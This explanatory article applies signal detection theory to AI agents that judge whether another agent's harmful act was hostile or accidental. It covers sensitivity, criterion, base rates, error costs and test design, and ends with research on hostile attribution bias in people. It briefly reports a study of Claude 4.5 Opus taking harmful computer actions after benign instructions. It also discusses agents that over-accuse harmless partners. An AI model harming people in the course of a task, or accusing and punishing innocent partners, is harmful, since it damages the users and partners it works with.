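# Separating sensitivity from response bias in AI agents' judgments of hostility

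## Two causes of excess hostile readings

An AI agent is a program, today usually one that runs on a language model, that takes actions to complete a task, such as editing files, sending messages, placing orders or negotiating. Many agents work alongside other agents and people, and eventually a partner does something harmful, like overwriting a shared file or failing to deliver its half of a bargain. The agent then has to decide whether this was an attack or an accident, because it may need to lock out an attacker but do little more than send a polite message after an accident.

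A judgment that another agent acted, or will act, with intent to harm is a *hostile reading*. Plenty of hostile readings are correct. An agent that makes too many of them, though, punishes partners who meant no harm and ruins cooperation that was going well. (Psychologists know a similar tendency in people as hostile attribution bias.)

*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) studies a very small version of the problem, using simulated learning agents rather than language models. Two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Each move has a fixed probability of being flipped before it takes effect, so a player who sees a defection may face a hostile partner or a friendly one whose move was flipped. Such players are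 usually programmed to record only the moves that took effect. They cannot represent that a partner meant to cooperate, and they retaliate too much.

People find this judgment hard too. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), human annotators read records of Claude 4.5 Opus operating a computer and causing harm after harmless instructions. They judged whether the model had taken deliberate steps towards the harm or had made a mistake while pursuing a harmless goal. Agreement between annotators was 0.453, where 1 is perfect, across four criteria that also covered the user's intent and the harm itself. The researchers considered that high enough for such a difficult task.

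An agent can call harmless conduct hostile too often for two different reasons. It may be bad at telling attacks from accidents, or it may tell them apart well but still judge conduct hostile on weak evidence. Both agents look equally paranoid to a partner they misjudge. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence, measures each cause with a separate number.

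Signal detection theory dates from the 1950s and has military roots. Acoustics Today (2021) traces it to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal detectors and Spike Tanner applied the ideas to human perception. A radar operator who sees a blip on a noisy screen must decide whether it is a plane, and the number of planes the operator detects means little unless we also count the false alarms. David Green and John Swets, who had worked with Tanner, set out the mature theory in a 1966 book that researchers still cite as the standard source. Psychologists have since applied it to memory, medical diagnosis, lie detection and jury decisions.

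### Four outcomes, two rates

A partner either meant harm or did not, and the agent either says "hostile" or does not. That leaves four possible outcomes.

| | Agent says "hostile" | Agent says "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Partner meant harm | Hit | Miss |
| Partner meant no harm | False alarm | Correct rejection |

*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) applies this scheme to a human judgment close to hostility: whether a scowling person is angry. Some people scowl because they are angry and others because they are concentrating, and the two groups overlap in how hard they scowl. Because of this overlap, a perceiver who wants to miss fewer angry people has to accept more false alarms.

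The *hit rate* (H) is the share of truly hostile cases that the agent judges hostile, and the *false-alarm rate* (FA) is the share of harmless cases that it judges hostile. These two rates summarize the whole table, because the remaining hostile cases are misses and the remaining harmless cases are correct rejections.

Three invented agents each judge 100 hostile and 100 harmless cases. The reference agent catches 84 of the hostile cases and raises 16 false alarms. Agent X catches 69 hostile cases and raises 31 false alarms. Agent Y also raises 31 false alarms, but it catches 93 hostile cases.

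| | H | FA | d' | c | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference agent | .84 | .16 | 2 | 0 | .92 |
| Agent X | .69 | .31 | 1 | 0 | .76 |
| Agent Y | .93 | .31 | 2 | −0.5 | .92 |

The false-alarm count alone is a poor basis for diagnosing X and Y, as the remaining columns show. Each has about twice as many false alarms as the reference agent, so an auditor who looks only at that count will find them equally at fault.

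### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that the judge's evidence for hostility in each case can be represented as a single number on a line. Hostile cases produce more evidence on average, but an accident that looks terrible can produce more than careful sabotage that looks like clumsiness. On this line, the harmless cases form one bell curve and the hostile cases form another further to the right, with some overlap. The judge picks a point on the line and says "hostile" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

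*Sensitivity*, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average). The *criterion*, c, is the point at which the judge starts to say "hostile", measured from the midpoint between the curves. Nobody can see the curves inside a judge's head, or inside a language model, but the two rates are enough to work out both numbers:

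d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

Here z turns a share into a distance from the mean of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. About 84% of the area under the curve lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(.84) is about 1. Likewise, z(.50) is 0 and z(.16) is about −1.

For the reference agent, 84% of hostile cases exceed the criterion, so the average hostile case lies one standard deviation above it. Only 16% of harmless cases exceed it, so the average harmless case lies one standard deviation below it. The averages are therefore two standard deviations apart (d' = 2), and the criterion is halfway between them (c = 0). The encyclopedia entry *Signal Detection Theory* gives a worked example with the same rates for a person trying to recognise faces.

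For Agent X, z(.69) is about 0.5 and z(.31) is about −0.5, so d' is 1 and c is 0. X has the same criterion as the reference agent, but the two kinds of case are only half as far apart for X. For Agent Y, z(.93) is about 1.5 and z(.31) is about −0.5, so d' is 2, the same as the reference agent's, and c is −0.5. An agent with a negative c is inclined to say "hostile", and one with a positive c is reluctant to. This tendency to favour one answer regardless of the case is *response bias*.

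Authors define the criterion differently, so readers should check which convention a source uses. Some leave out the minus sign, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, and a negative value then means the opposite. Landy, in the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, measures the criterion from the average harmless case instead of the midpoint, which adds half of d' to every value. Because z is infinite for a rate of exactly 0 or 1, the formulas give no finite result for an agent with no false alarms. One common fix is to add half a case to each of the four cells of the table before computing the rates. Both formulas also assume two bell curves of equal width, which isn't always true of real judges.

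### The same false alarms, different remedies

Suppose the developers of Agents X and Y want to reduce false alarms to the reference agent's 16%. For Y, they only need to raise the criterion by half a standard deviation, perhaps by instructing the agent to demand stronger evidence. Y's hits would then fall by 9 per 100 hostile cases and its false alarms by 15 per 100 non-hostile cases, which would match the reference agent's performance.

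Raising X's criterion by half a standard deviation would also bring its false alarms down to 16%, but its hit rate would fall to 50%, so it would miss half of all attacks. X needs to tell the cases apart better, which might require better information (access logs, the partner's earlier messages), training on cases with a known cause, or a more capable model. Better discrimination would help Y as well, but with c still at −0.5, its d' would have to rise from 2 to 3 to bring false alarms down to 16%, which would take much more work than raising its criterion.

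Factories have had this problem with human inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the cause is usually a change in response bias, and the remedies factories adopted on that basis would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity. They also cite work on juries in which the judge's definition of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

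Overall accuracy depends on both sensitivity and response bias, so it cannot show which problem an agent has. X is right in 69% of its cases, Y in 81% and the reference agent in 84%. Y therefore looks like a slightly worse judge than the reference agent, although it separates the cases equally well. A stronger bias can lower accuracy further without reducing sensitivity. The encyclopedia entry *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a person with a hit rate of .98 and a false-alarm rate of .50, who scores only 74% despite having a d' of 2.

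*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides real examples from language models, though for a different judgment, whether a request warrants using a software tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly identical accuracies, 0.65 and 0.64, when requests that warranted the tool and requests that didn't were weighted equally. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it most of the time, often when it should not have. Both models distinguished the two kinds of request about equally well. This shows that one accuracy figure can hide opposite biases in language models too, but it isn't evidence of how either model judges hostility.

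### Moving the criterion, and grading the evidence

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate describe a judge at one criterion. If the judge moves its criterion from very strict to very lax while its sensitivity stays the same, both rates rise, and the pairs trace a curve from the corner where it never says "hostile" to the corner where it always does. This is the *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*. Agent Y and the reference agent lie on the same curve, and Agent X lies on a lower one. At a false-alarm rate of 31%, X has a hit rate of 69% and Y has a hit rate of 93%. Changing X's criterion cannot move it onto Y's curve.

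The area under the curve (*AUC*) therefore measures sensitivity without fixing a criterion. It runs from .5 for a judge who can only guess to 1 for a perfect one. Landy shows that the AUC equals the expected share of right answers when a judge sees one hostile and one harmless case side by side and must pick the hostile one. Y would pick correctly 92% of the time and X 76%. A general readiness to say "hostile" doesn't affect the choice, because the judge must pick exactly one case from each pair.

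An experimenter can draw the curve by asking the judge for ratings, say from 1 ("certainly harmless") to 6 ("certainly hostile"), instead of making it repeatedly change its threshold for answering "hostile". The experimenter first counts every rating above 1 as "hostile" and computes the two rates, then counts only ratings above 2, and so on up to ratings above 5, which gives five points on the curve.

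Another approach varies the strength of the evidence instead. The experimenter builds a series of cases from plain accident to plain attack and gives each an *evidence score*, a number that says how strongly the case points to hostility and that does not depend on the judge under test. The share of "hostile" answers plotted against this score is the *psychometric function*, typically an S-shaped curve. A steep curve means that small differences in evidence change the answer, so steepness reflects sensitivity. The score at which the share reaches one half is the crossing point, and it plays the part of the criterion. Dong and colleagues fit such a curve to their models' answers about tools, with the equation

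P(yes) = σ(a(s − τ))

where s is the evidence score, a the slope, τ the crossing point and σ a standard S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1.

X and Y part company visibly on such a plot. Put the typical accident at a score of −1, the typical attack at +1 and the evenly balanced case at 0, and let each agent judge cases at several fixed scores. With curves that match the rates given above, the shares of "hostile" answers come out like this:

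| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 7% | 16% | 31% | 50% | 69% |
| Agent Y | 1% | 7% | 31% | 69% | 93% |

The curves cross at the typical accident, so the two agents raise equal numbers of false alarms there. Y is less suspicious than X on the plainest accidents. It hardly ever mistakes them for attacks, while X still does so 7% of the time.

### Why ambiguous cases are not enough

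A natural test for excess suspicion is to write stories in which a partner causes harm for reasons left unclear, and count how often the agent answers "hostile". An agent that gives that answer most of the time looks biased.

But a single count cannot determine two unknowns. If an agent answers "hostile" to 69% of the stories, it could be Agent Y reading evenly balanced stories, which score 0, or Agent X reading stories at +1, which are as incriminating as an ordinary attack. Whoever wrote the stories may feel sure they are balanced, but has no cases of known intent to check them against. If the stories lean towards accident and score −1, X and Y give exactly the same answers, and the test finds no difference between them.

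If the stories sat at 0, X would answer "hostile" to half of them and Y to 69%. An author who somehow knew the stories' position could take that gap as evidence that Y has a lower criterion, but could not work out either agent's sensitivity from the two percentages.

The encyclopedia entry *Signal Detection Theory* describes a similar mistake, which it calls still surprisingly common. A person studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw this one" every time. The person could have a perfect memory, or could remember nothing and say yes out of habit. The examiner can distinguish the two only by mixing in new faces. Likewise, a test of hostile readings needs both known attacks and known accidents, so that the examiner can count hits and false alarms. Ambiguous stories can be added as intermediate points on the curve.

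### When a low criterion is the right one

Nothing so far makes Y's low criterion a mistake. Whether it is one depends on what errors cost and on how common hostility is.

Let p be the *base rate*, the share of hostile cases among all the cases the agent meets. Let the cost of a false alarm be how much worse it is than a correct rejection, and the cost of a miss how much worse it is than a hit. Given the evidence in a particular case, saying "hostile" risks the cost of a false alarm, weighted by the probability that the partner is harmless. Saying "harmless" risks the cost of a miss, weighted by the probability that the partner is hostile. The agent does best, on average, to say "hostile" when the second of these expected costs is the larger. With Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the condition becomes

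likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of false alarm / cost of miss]

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be from a hostile partner than from a harmless one. If hostile and harmless cases are equally common and both errors are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1 and the best criterion is the midpoint, c = 0. In general, the best c is the natural logarithm of the right-hand side divided by d'. The same stakes should therefore move a poor judge further from the midpoint than a good one, because a poor judge has weaker evidence to weigh against them.

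Agent Y says "hostile" once the likelihood ratio exceeds about 0.37, which means it does so even when the evidence is up to 2.7 times more probable from a harmless partner. This is the best policy available to Y if half its cases are hostile and a miss is 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Those conditions would not be unusual for an agent that guards a payment system. If a miss counts as 3 penalty points and a false alarm as 1, errors over the 200 cases total 52 points for Y, 64 for the reference agent and 124 for Agent X. If both errors count as 1 point, the reference agent has the lowest total at 32, followed by Y at 38 and X at 62.

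The rarer hostility is, the higher the criterion should be. If only one case in ten is hostile, Y's criterion makes sense only if a miss is about 24 times as bad as a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, the best criterion for an agent with Y's sensitivity is about +1.1, so even the "neutral" reference agent is much too quick to accuse. Out of 1,000 such cases, Y would correctly identify 93 attacks and wrongly accuse 279 harmless partners, so three in four of its accusations would be false. Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener, who has reason to set a low criterion because a missed bomb is a catastrophe, and reason to set a high one because almost no suitcase contains a bomb. When base rates or payoffs are lopsided, people tend to move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough.

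The same rule applies to the noisy game. If chance flips 5% of moves, a defection is 19 times as likely from a player who meant to defect as from one who meant to cooperate. If both kinds of misreading are equally bad, a player following the rule should read a defection as hostile unless it was already more than 95% sure that its partner intended to cooperate. Mahadew and Shock derive this threshold for a player who considers one round at a time.

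Their simulations also suggest that p should not be treated as fixed. When two intention-inferring players met, the share of rounds in which both cooperated fell to a quarter as the flip rate rose from 10% to 15%. Retaliation for accidents had provoked real retaliation, which provoked more. According to Mahadew and Shock's analysis, the players could still tell noise from hostility at that stage, and they retaliated because hostile intent had become the more likely explanation. An agent that accuses too readily can therefore raise the base rate of hostility around it, and anyone who then uses that measured base rate in the formula will find the agent's low criterion justified.

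## What the two numbers can and cannot identify

An auditor can infer from Agent Y's criterion of −0.5 that Y says "hostile" readily, but not why. The criterion, c, depends only on the observed hit and false-alarm rates, and at least four different changes inside a judge would each turn the reference agent's rates into Y's (a hit rate of .93 and a false-alarm rate of .31).

| What differs from the reference agent | How large the difference must be |
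|---|---|
| The evidence | Every case, hostile or harmless, looks half a standard deviation more hostile |
| The expected base rate | The agent assumes that 73% of partners are hostile, instead of half |
| The costs | The agent treats a miss as 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm |
| The answer word | The agent favours the word "hostile" by the equivalent of half a standard deviation of evidence |

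An agent with altered evidence misreads what happened. But an agent may also read each case exactly as the reference agent does and still answer differently, because it assumes an unusual base rate, weighs errors unusually or favours one response word.

### When everything looks more hostile

A factor that changes only c need not have acted on the decision, although many researchers assume so because they take d' to measure perception and c to measure decisions. Witt, Taylor and colleagues show this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer with outward-pointing tails than with inward-pointing ones. Psychologists widely agree that this illusion is perceptual.

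Witt and colleagues simulated ten observers, who each judged 1,000 lines, half of them 5 cm long and half 7 cm. Each observer perceived the lengths with random error and answered "long" whenever the perceived length exceeded 6 cm. Outward tails made the perceived lines 13% longer and inward tails made them 13% shorter, which shifted the midpoint between the perceived short and long lines by about 0.8 cm in either direction. The 6 cm cutoff stayed the same, but the tails changed c and did not change d'. When the researchers reran the simulation with undistorted perception and a shifted cutoff, they got similar values of both numbers.

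This happens because c measures the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the two bell curves. If both curves shift to the right by the same amount, the distance between them, d', stays the same, but a fixed criterion then lies further to the left of the midpoint. Training that made every act look half a standard deviation more hostile would therefore lower c by 0.5 without changing how much evidence the agent requires.

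The term "response bias" is easy to misread because it sounds like a habit of answering. Witt and colleagues trace some of the confusion to tutorials, including the one by Stanislaw and Todorov, which describes a negative c as a bias towards responding "yes". A reader can easily take that for a strategy, but a negative c means only that "yes" answers are frequent relative to the evidence.

The choice of baseline can also reverse the conclusion. People who see one flash together with two beeps often report two flashes. Earlier researchers compared two-beep trials with silent trials, found a lower d' with the beeps, and concluded that the illusion was perceptual. Witt and colleagues compared two-beep trials with one-beep trials instead. Sensitivity was then nearly equal (about .73 and .83), while c differed by more than 3 on the scale they used. Under the usual interpretation, changing the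 baseline would turn a perceptual illusion into a matter of decision. Comparing a trained agent with only one earlier version of it could mislead in the same way.

Witt and colleagues allow an exception for influences that move only one of the curves. If a listener has to detect a faint tone against silence, something that makes tones sound louder affects only the trials with a tone, so it changes d'. They conclude that c then reflects decisions alone. But c can still change if it is measured from the midpoint between the curves. Suppose the reference agent began to see attacks as one standard deviation more hostile, while its view of accidents stayed the same. Its d' would rise from 2 to 3, but c would also fall from 0 to −0.5, because the midpoint moved. The false-alarm rate would stay at 16%, so it would be a better sign than c that the agent's rule had not changed.

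Judgments of hostility rarely fit the exception, because accidents also leave something to interpret, such as a deleted file or a broken promise. An influence that makes such things look sinister can affect judgments of both accidents and attacks.

An experimenter can at least separate out a preference for one response. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* describes an experiment in which people discriminated between two symmetric alternatives, and the researchers varied the instructions so that the same perception called for a different response. A preference for one response stays with that response when the instructions change, whereas a bias in the evidence follows what the person perceives. Of 32 participants, 30 had a bias in the evidence and 15 had a preference for one response.

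A similar test of an AI agent would swap the letters that stand for the two answers. Suppose c is −0.5 when "A" means hostile and −0.1 when "B" does. The average, −0.3, is the bias toward answering "hostile" whichever letter stands for it, and a preference for the letter A shifts c by 0.2 in either direction. The −0.3 could still come from the evidence, the assumed base rate or how serious the agent considers each kind of error. Prompts that state and vary the base rate and the seriousness of each error would narrow down the source further, and readings of the model's internal states offer a partial way to examine the rest.

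If the only aim is fewer false alarms, the cause may not matter, because raising the criterion would work equally well whether the evidence or the policy had shifted. But an agent that misreads accidents will probably also describe them as attacks in its reports to colleagues, who may then act on them. An agent that merely overrates the harm of a miss could write an accurate report, and it should accuse less often once someone tells it how much harm a false accusation does.

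### Balakrishnan's challenge

Witt and colleagues show that c can change while the decision rule stays the same. In the late 1990s, the psychologist Balakrishnan had made the stronger claim that when experimenters change how common a signal is, people keep the same rule but encode the evidence differently. Applied to hostility, this would mean that a warning about frequent attacks changes how suspicious a log file looks, but not how suspicious it must look before the judge calls it an attack.

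According to the standard theory, people who expect few signals move only their criterion and the two bell curves stay the same, so confidence ratings collected with rare signals should trace the same ROC curve as ratings collected with common ones. Balakrishnan tested this in one of his experiments, where signals appeared on half the trials in one condition and a tenth in the other, and found that the two ROC curves crossed.

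Balakrishnan also looked for the point on the rating scale where the hit rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by the most. At that point, the evidence is equally likely to occur on either kind of trial. If people had become more reluctant to report a signal, the boundary between their "yes" and "no" answers should have moved away from that point, but the two still coincided. Some low-confidence answers were also wrong more often than right, which would not happen if people had moved the boundary to the best place for the new base rate.

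Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, reanalyzed Balakrishnan's 1999 data, in which four people judged lines as short or long and rated their confidence on a scale up to 100. Kornbrot computed several measures of bias, and all except Ω, which Balakrishnan and his colleagues had proposed, showed that the participants controlled their bias. This is a good reason to keep using the older measures to detect bias, but it is weaker evidence about where the bias arises, because measures such as c would change in the same way if the encoding had changed.

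A second reply was the decision-noise model of 2008, in which the criterion can still shift but also varies from trial to trial. The boundaries between confidence ratings vary too, perhaps more than the criterion, which is the boundary between "yes" and "no". In simulations where all the boundaries were equally variable, Balakrishnan's test detected true shifts of the criterion. When the rating boundaries were four times as variable as the criterion, the test missed a small shift and gave an ambiguous result for a shift twice as large. The simulated ROC curves crossed, as his had. The model could also produce low-confidence answers that were mostly wrong, provided the criterion moved in the right direction but not far enough.

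Crossed curves could therefore result from a fixed rule with altered encoding or from a moving rule with unsteady ratings. Balakrishnan's evidence doesn't establish his claim, though the claim could be right in some cases. *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation* also attributes strategic changes in bias to how people gather evidence, and locates this process in the visual cortex.

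A criterion that varies from case to case can make an agent look less sensitive than it is, because the formula for d' does not separate noise in the criterion from noise in the evidence. *Signal Detection With Criterion Noise*, by Benjamin, Diaz and Wee, challenges the usual assumption that people place their criterion without noise, and applies an alternative to recognition memory. If Agent Y's criterion varied as much as the evidence does, its hit rate would fall from 93% to 86%, its false-alarm rate would rise from 31% to 36%, and its computed d' would drop from 2 to 1.4. In that case, Y's developers should look for whatever makes its criterion drift, such as irrelevant differences in prompt wording, rather than give it better logs.

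All these experiments concern people looking at simple displays. Balakrishnan's possibility could also apply to language models, since a model that reads a warning about attackers before the log may process the log differently. Most language models process text from left to right, so if an experimenter put the warning after the log, the model would process the log without it, and any effect of the warning would have to arise later.

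### A poor judge should look more biased

The best criterion, as explained earlier, depends on sensitivity as well as on the best likelihood-ratio cutoff, here written β:

c* = ln(β) / d'

Suppose that one partner in five is hostile, and that a false alarm adds 1 penalty point and a miss adds 10. Then β is (.8/.2) × (1/10) = 0.4 for every judge, but the best criterion still differs between judges.

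| d' | c* | H | FA | Penalty per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.46 | .93 | .29 | 380 |
| 1 | −0.92 | .92 | .66 | 686 |

The poor judge minimizes its penalty by accusing two thirds of its harmless partners. If it adopted the better judge's criterion of −0.46, it would accuse only 48% of them, but it would miss twice as many attacks and its penalty would rise to 725. A judge with no sensitivity should call everyone hostile, because the penalty for that is 800 points, while the penalty for calling everyone harmless is 2,000.

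Both judges apply the same policy to the same stakes, but an auditor who compares their c values will conclude that one is twice as biased as the other. The product of c and d', which equals ln(β), is −0.92 for both judges and gives a fairer comparison.

Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, call the set of best criteria for all levels of sensitivity the line of optimal response. They warn that researchers who ignore it will miscount impairments. If a person has poor sensitivity and an extreme criterion, researchers may count two problems when the criterion is a sensible adjustment to the poor sensitivity. If the criterion is ordinary, they may miss a second problem, which is that the person has not made that adjustment. Agent X could be an example of the second case. If X took over a job for which Y's criterion is right, X's best criterion would be −1, with a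 false-alarm rate of 69%. Its actual c of 0 looks neutral, but in that job it would mean that X was not adjusting for its poor sensitivity.

People seem to adjust their criterion somewhat to their own sensitivity. Lynn and Barrett report on participants who earned points for judging whether faces were angry. Misses were heavily penalised for one group of 67 people, which favoured a low criterion. Angry faces were rare for another group of 75, which favoured a high one. In both groups, less sensitive people tended to have more extreme criteria, with correlations of .26 and −.48 between d' and c (the signs differ because the best criterion is negative in the first group and positive in the second). People nearer the line of optimal response earned more points. When misses were heavily penalised, people who were readier to judge a face angry were less accurate but earned more points.

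The correlation of .26 is weak, though, and both correlations compare different people, so they don't show that a given person's criterion shifts when the task gets harder. The direct test is to hold the payoffs fixed and vary the difficulty, and Kornbrot counts relatively few studies that do this. Language models would be convenient subjects because an experimenter could keep the stakes in the prompt the same, remove some log entries, and see whether c moves away from 0 as d' falls.

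If an agent does adjust in this way, a loss of sensitivity in training could also lower its criterion, and that loss alone would lead the agent to accuse far more partners. Developers who mistook the low c for a separate fault and raised it would make the agent's decisions worse, given their own stakes. Before raising c, they can compare the product of c and d' with its value before training. If the product hasn't changed, the loss of sensitivity is enough to explain the change in c.

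### Curves of unequal width

So far the hostile and harmless curves have had the same width. But attacks may well be more varied than accidents, since some attackers are blatant and others try to hide. Suppose the evidence from harmless cases has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the evidence from hostile cases has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.25. An agent first says "hostile" when the evidence exceeds 0.5 and later, after a stricter instruction, only when it exceeds 1.5.

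| Cutoff | H | FA | Computed d' | Computed c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | .79 | .31 | 1.3 | −0.15 |
| 1.5 | .50 | .07 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The agent's ability to discriminate has not changed, yet d' has gone up by 0.2. The formula measures the distance from the cutoff to each mean in units of that curve's standard deviation. Moving the cutoff up by 1 adds a full standard deviation to its distance from the harmless mean but subtracts only 0.8 of a standard deviation from its distance below the hostile mean. A developer would conclude that the stricter instruction had made the agent more perceptive, or that a looser one had damaged its judgment.

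Verde, Macmillan and Rotello (2006) found that unequal widths distort sensitivity measures computed from a single pair of rates, however many trials there are. Larger tests can even make the wrong conclusion look certain. With 100 cases of each kind per condition, random error in the difference between the two d' values is about 0.3, enough to hide the rise of 0.2. With 10,000 cases, the error is about 0.03, and the rise is clearly visible. Tests of that size are much easier to run on language models than on people, and language models' judgments can also have unequal widths.

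The remedy is to measure the widths. Researchers plot z(H) against z(FA) for several criteria, which gives the *z-ROC*. If both curves are bell-shaped, the points lie on a straight line whose slope, s, is the standard deviation of the harmless cases divided by that of the hostile ones. Here s is 1/1.25, or 0.8. A slope of 1 means equal widths. The measure d_a then takes the place of d':

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(FA)]

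d_a equals the distance between the two means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. In the example, the bracketed term is 1.2 at both cutoffs, so d_a is 1.33 before and after the instruction. When s is 1, d_a and d' are the same. In *Stop using d′ and start using da*, Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein urge memory researchers to make the switch. They use real recognition data to examine how often the various measures indicate a difference in sensitivity where none exists.

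A single pair of rates cannot determine the slope of the z-ROC, because infinitely many lines pass through one point. Confidence ratings are the easiest source of more points, but they bring back the problem of how judges assign confidence. *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) simulated a judge with curves of equal width whose confidence was more informative for one answer than for the other. A model with unequal widths fitted the data well. Conversely, data from unequal widths looked like a difference in the quality of confidence. Kornbrot adds that if the boundaries for extreme ratings are less steady than the others, the z-ROC will not be straight.

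A slope of 0.8 from an agent's ratings might mean that attacks are more varied, or that the agent rates more carefully when it judges an act hostile than when it judges it harmless. An experimenter can avoid ratings by instructing the agent to be strict in one run and lenient in another, then plotting the yes-or-no answers from each run. This method assumes that the instructions change only the criterion, which Balakrishnan disputed. If both methods give the same slope, the estimate is much more reliable than one from either method alone.

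### Perfect scores

The method described earlier, adding half a case to each of the four cells, is called the log-linear correction. A common alternative changes only the extreme rates, replacing a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases of that kind. Hautus compared the two in simulations with known values of d'. Estimates with the log-linear correction approached the true value faster as the number of trials grew, although under some conditions a substantial error remained even with 400 trials.

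Either correction makes the result depend on the size of the test. For example, an agent that catches exactly half of all attacks and never raises a false alarm gets the following scores with the log-linear correction.

| Cases of each kind | d' | c |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

The 1,000-case test gives better grounds for thinking that false alarms are rare. But if one version of an agent took the short test and another took the long one, the difference of 1.3 in d' would not be evidence of their relative ability. Two versions should face equal numbers of cases, and the same correction should apply to both, even if only one needs it. Harder cases would help even more, because when an agent never errs on harmless cases, the test shows only that its false-alarm rate is low, and its exact d' depends on the correction.

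### Test cases and their labels

Since c is relative to the two curves, and the curves come from the test cases, the choice of cases affects c. Suppose the reference agent, which says "hostile" when the evidence score is above 0, takes three tests. In each, the average attack scores 2 points higher than the average accident.

| Cases in the test | Average accident | Average attack | H | FA | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
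| Tidy accidents, concealed attacks | −2 | 0 | .50 | .02 | 1 |
| Typical accidents, typical attacks | −1 | 1 | .84 | .16 | 0 |
| Ugly accidents, blatant attacks | 0 | 2 | .98 | .50 | −1 |

The agent applies the same rule throughout and d' is always 2, but its c values range from very trusting to very suspicious. The sign of c therefore describes an agent on a particular test. Two agents that judge the same cases can still be compared, subject to the caveats above about what a difference in c might mean.

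Sensitivity also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a test writer doubles the number of harmless cases in the middle test by adding accidents so plain that they score −3. The reference agent almost never gets these wrong, so its false-alarm rate falls from 16% to 8%. Its computed d' rises from 2 to 2.4, and its c rises to 0.2. Padding a benchmark with easy harmless cases will make any agent of this sort look more perceptive and less suspicious.

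To calculate either rate, someone must also decide which cases are truly hostile. That can be hard, as it was for the annotators of Claude 4.5 Opus's records. If annotators mislabel a random tenth of the attacks and a random tenth of the accidents, the reference agent's measured d' drops from 2 to 1.5, but its c stays at 0 because the errors are balanced.

One-sided errors create an apparent bias. Suppose annotators fail to recognise a fifth of the attacks and label them harmless. The reference agent still says "hostile" to most of these, correctly, but each such answer now counts as a false alarm. Its measured false-alarm rate goes up from 16% to 27%, its d' comes out at 1.6 and its c at −0.2. An agent with no bias would look paranoid because its examiners were too trusting. (The distortion would be smaller if the attacks that fooled the annotators tended to fool the agent too.)

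When annotators have only the same log as the agent, they must draw their own line between hostile and harmless, so the agent's c partly measures how far its line is from theirs. Experimenters can avoid this by setting the partner's intent themselves, for instance by instructing one program to sabotage a task and inserting a random fault into the work of another. The partner's intent is also known in Mahadew and Shock's simulated game.

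## Studies of aggressive people: biased, or more perceptive?

Many violent offenders say that their victims provoked or threatened them. Psychologists often explain such accounts by *hostile attribution bias*, the tendency to see hostile intent in others when the evidence for it is ambiguous or absent. Puzzo, Hamid‐Saifullah and colleagues (2026), in *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases*, describe an influential model of how this bias leads to violence. In the model, a person takes in social cues, interprets the other person's intent, thinks of possible responses and chooses one. Misreading the intent can make retaliation look justified.

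Other researchers think aggressive people report more anger because they are better at spotting it. In signal detection terms, these researchers expect a high d', while those who think aggressive people are biased expect a low criterion. Aggressive people could also have a low d', like Agent X. Many of the best-known experiments can't be used to distinguish between these accounts, because they measure only d', only the criterion, or neither.

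### Stories without a true answer

In much of the early work, researchers gave children a story in which someone causes harm for unclear reasons and asked about the character's motives. In *The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire (AIHQ)*, Combs, Penn and colleagues (2007) adapted this method for research on paranoia in adults. They wrote 25 short stories with bad outcomes and asked 200 students to rate each from 1 (accidental) to 7 (intentional). They kept the five with the highest average ratings (6.25 to 6.55), the five with the lowest (1.31 to 2.22) and the five closest to the midpoint.

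In one story, you walk past some teenagers at a mall and hear them start to laugh. Respondents write why the teenagers laughed. They then rate whether the laughter was on purpose, how angry it would make them and how much they would blame the teenagers. Two raters score how hostile the written reason is, from 1 to 5. In a sample of 322 students, these scores averaged 3.5 for the intentional stories, 2.5 for the ambiguous ones and 1.1 for the accidental ones. Students who blamed others more also scored higher on scales of paranoia and hostility.

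The teenagers exist only in the story, so there is no way to check why they laughed. A response that calls them hostile can't be scored as a hit or a false alarm, and d' can't be computed. The labels on the intentional and accidental stories come from other students' average opinions, so a d' based on them would measure agreement with those students. The accidental stories are also so clear that hardly anyone reads hostility into them, which leaves few false alarms to count.

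Combs and colleagues calculated the blame score by averaging ratings of intent, anger and blame, because the three were closely correlated. Someone who gets furious about honest mistakes could therefore score high without misreading anyone's intent.

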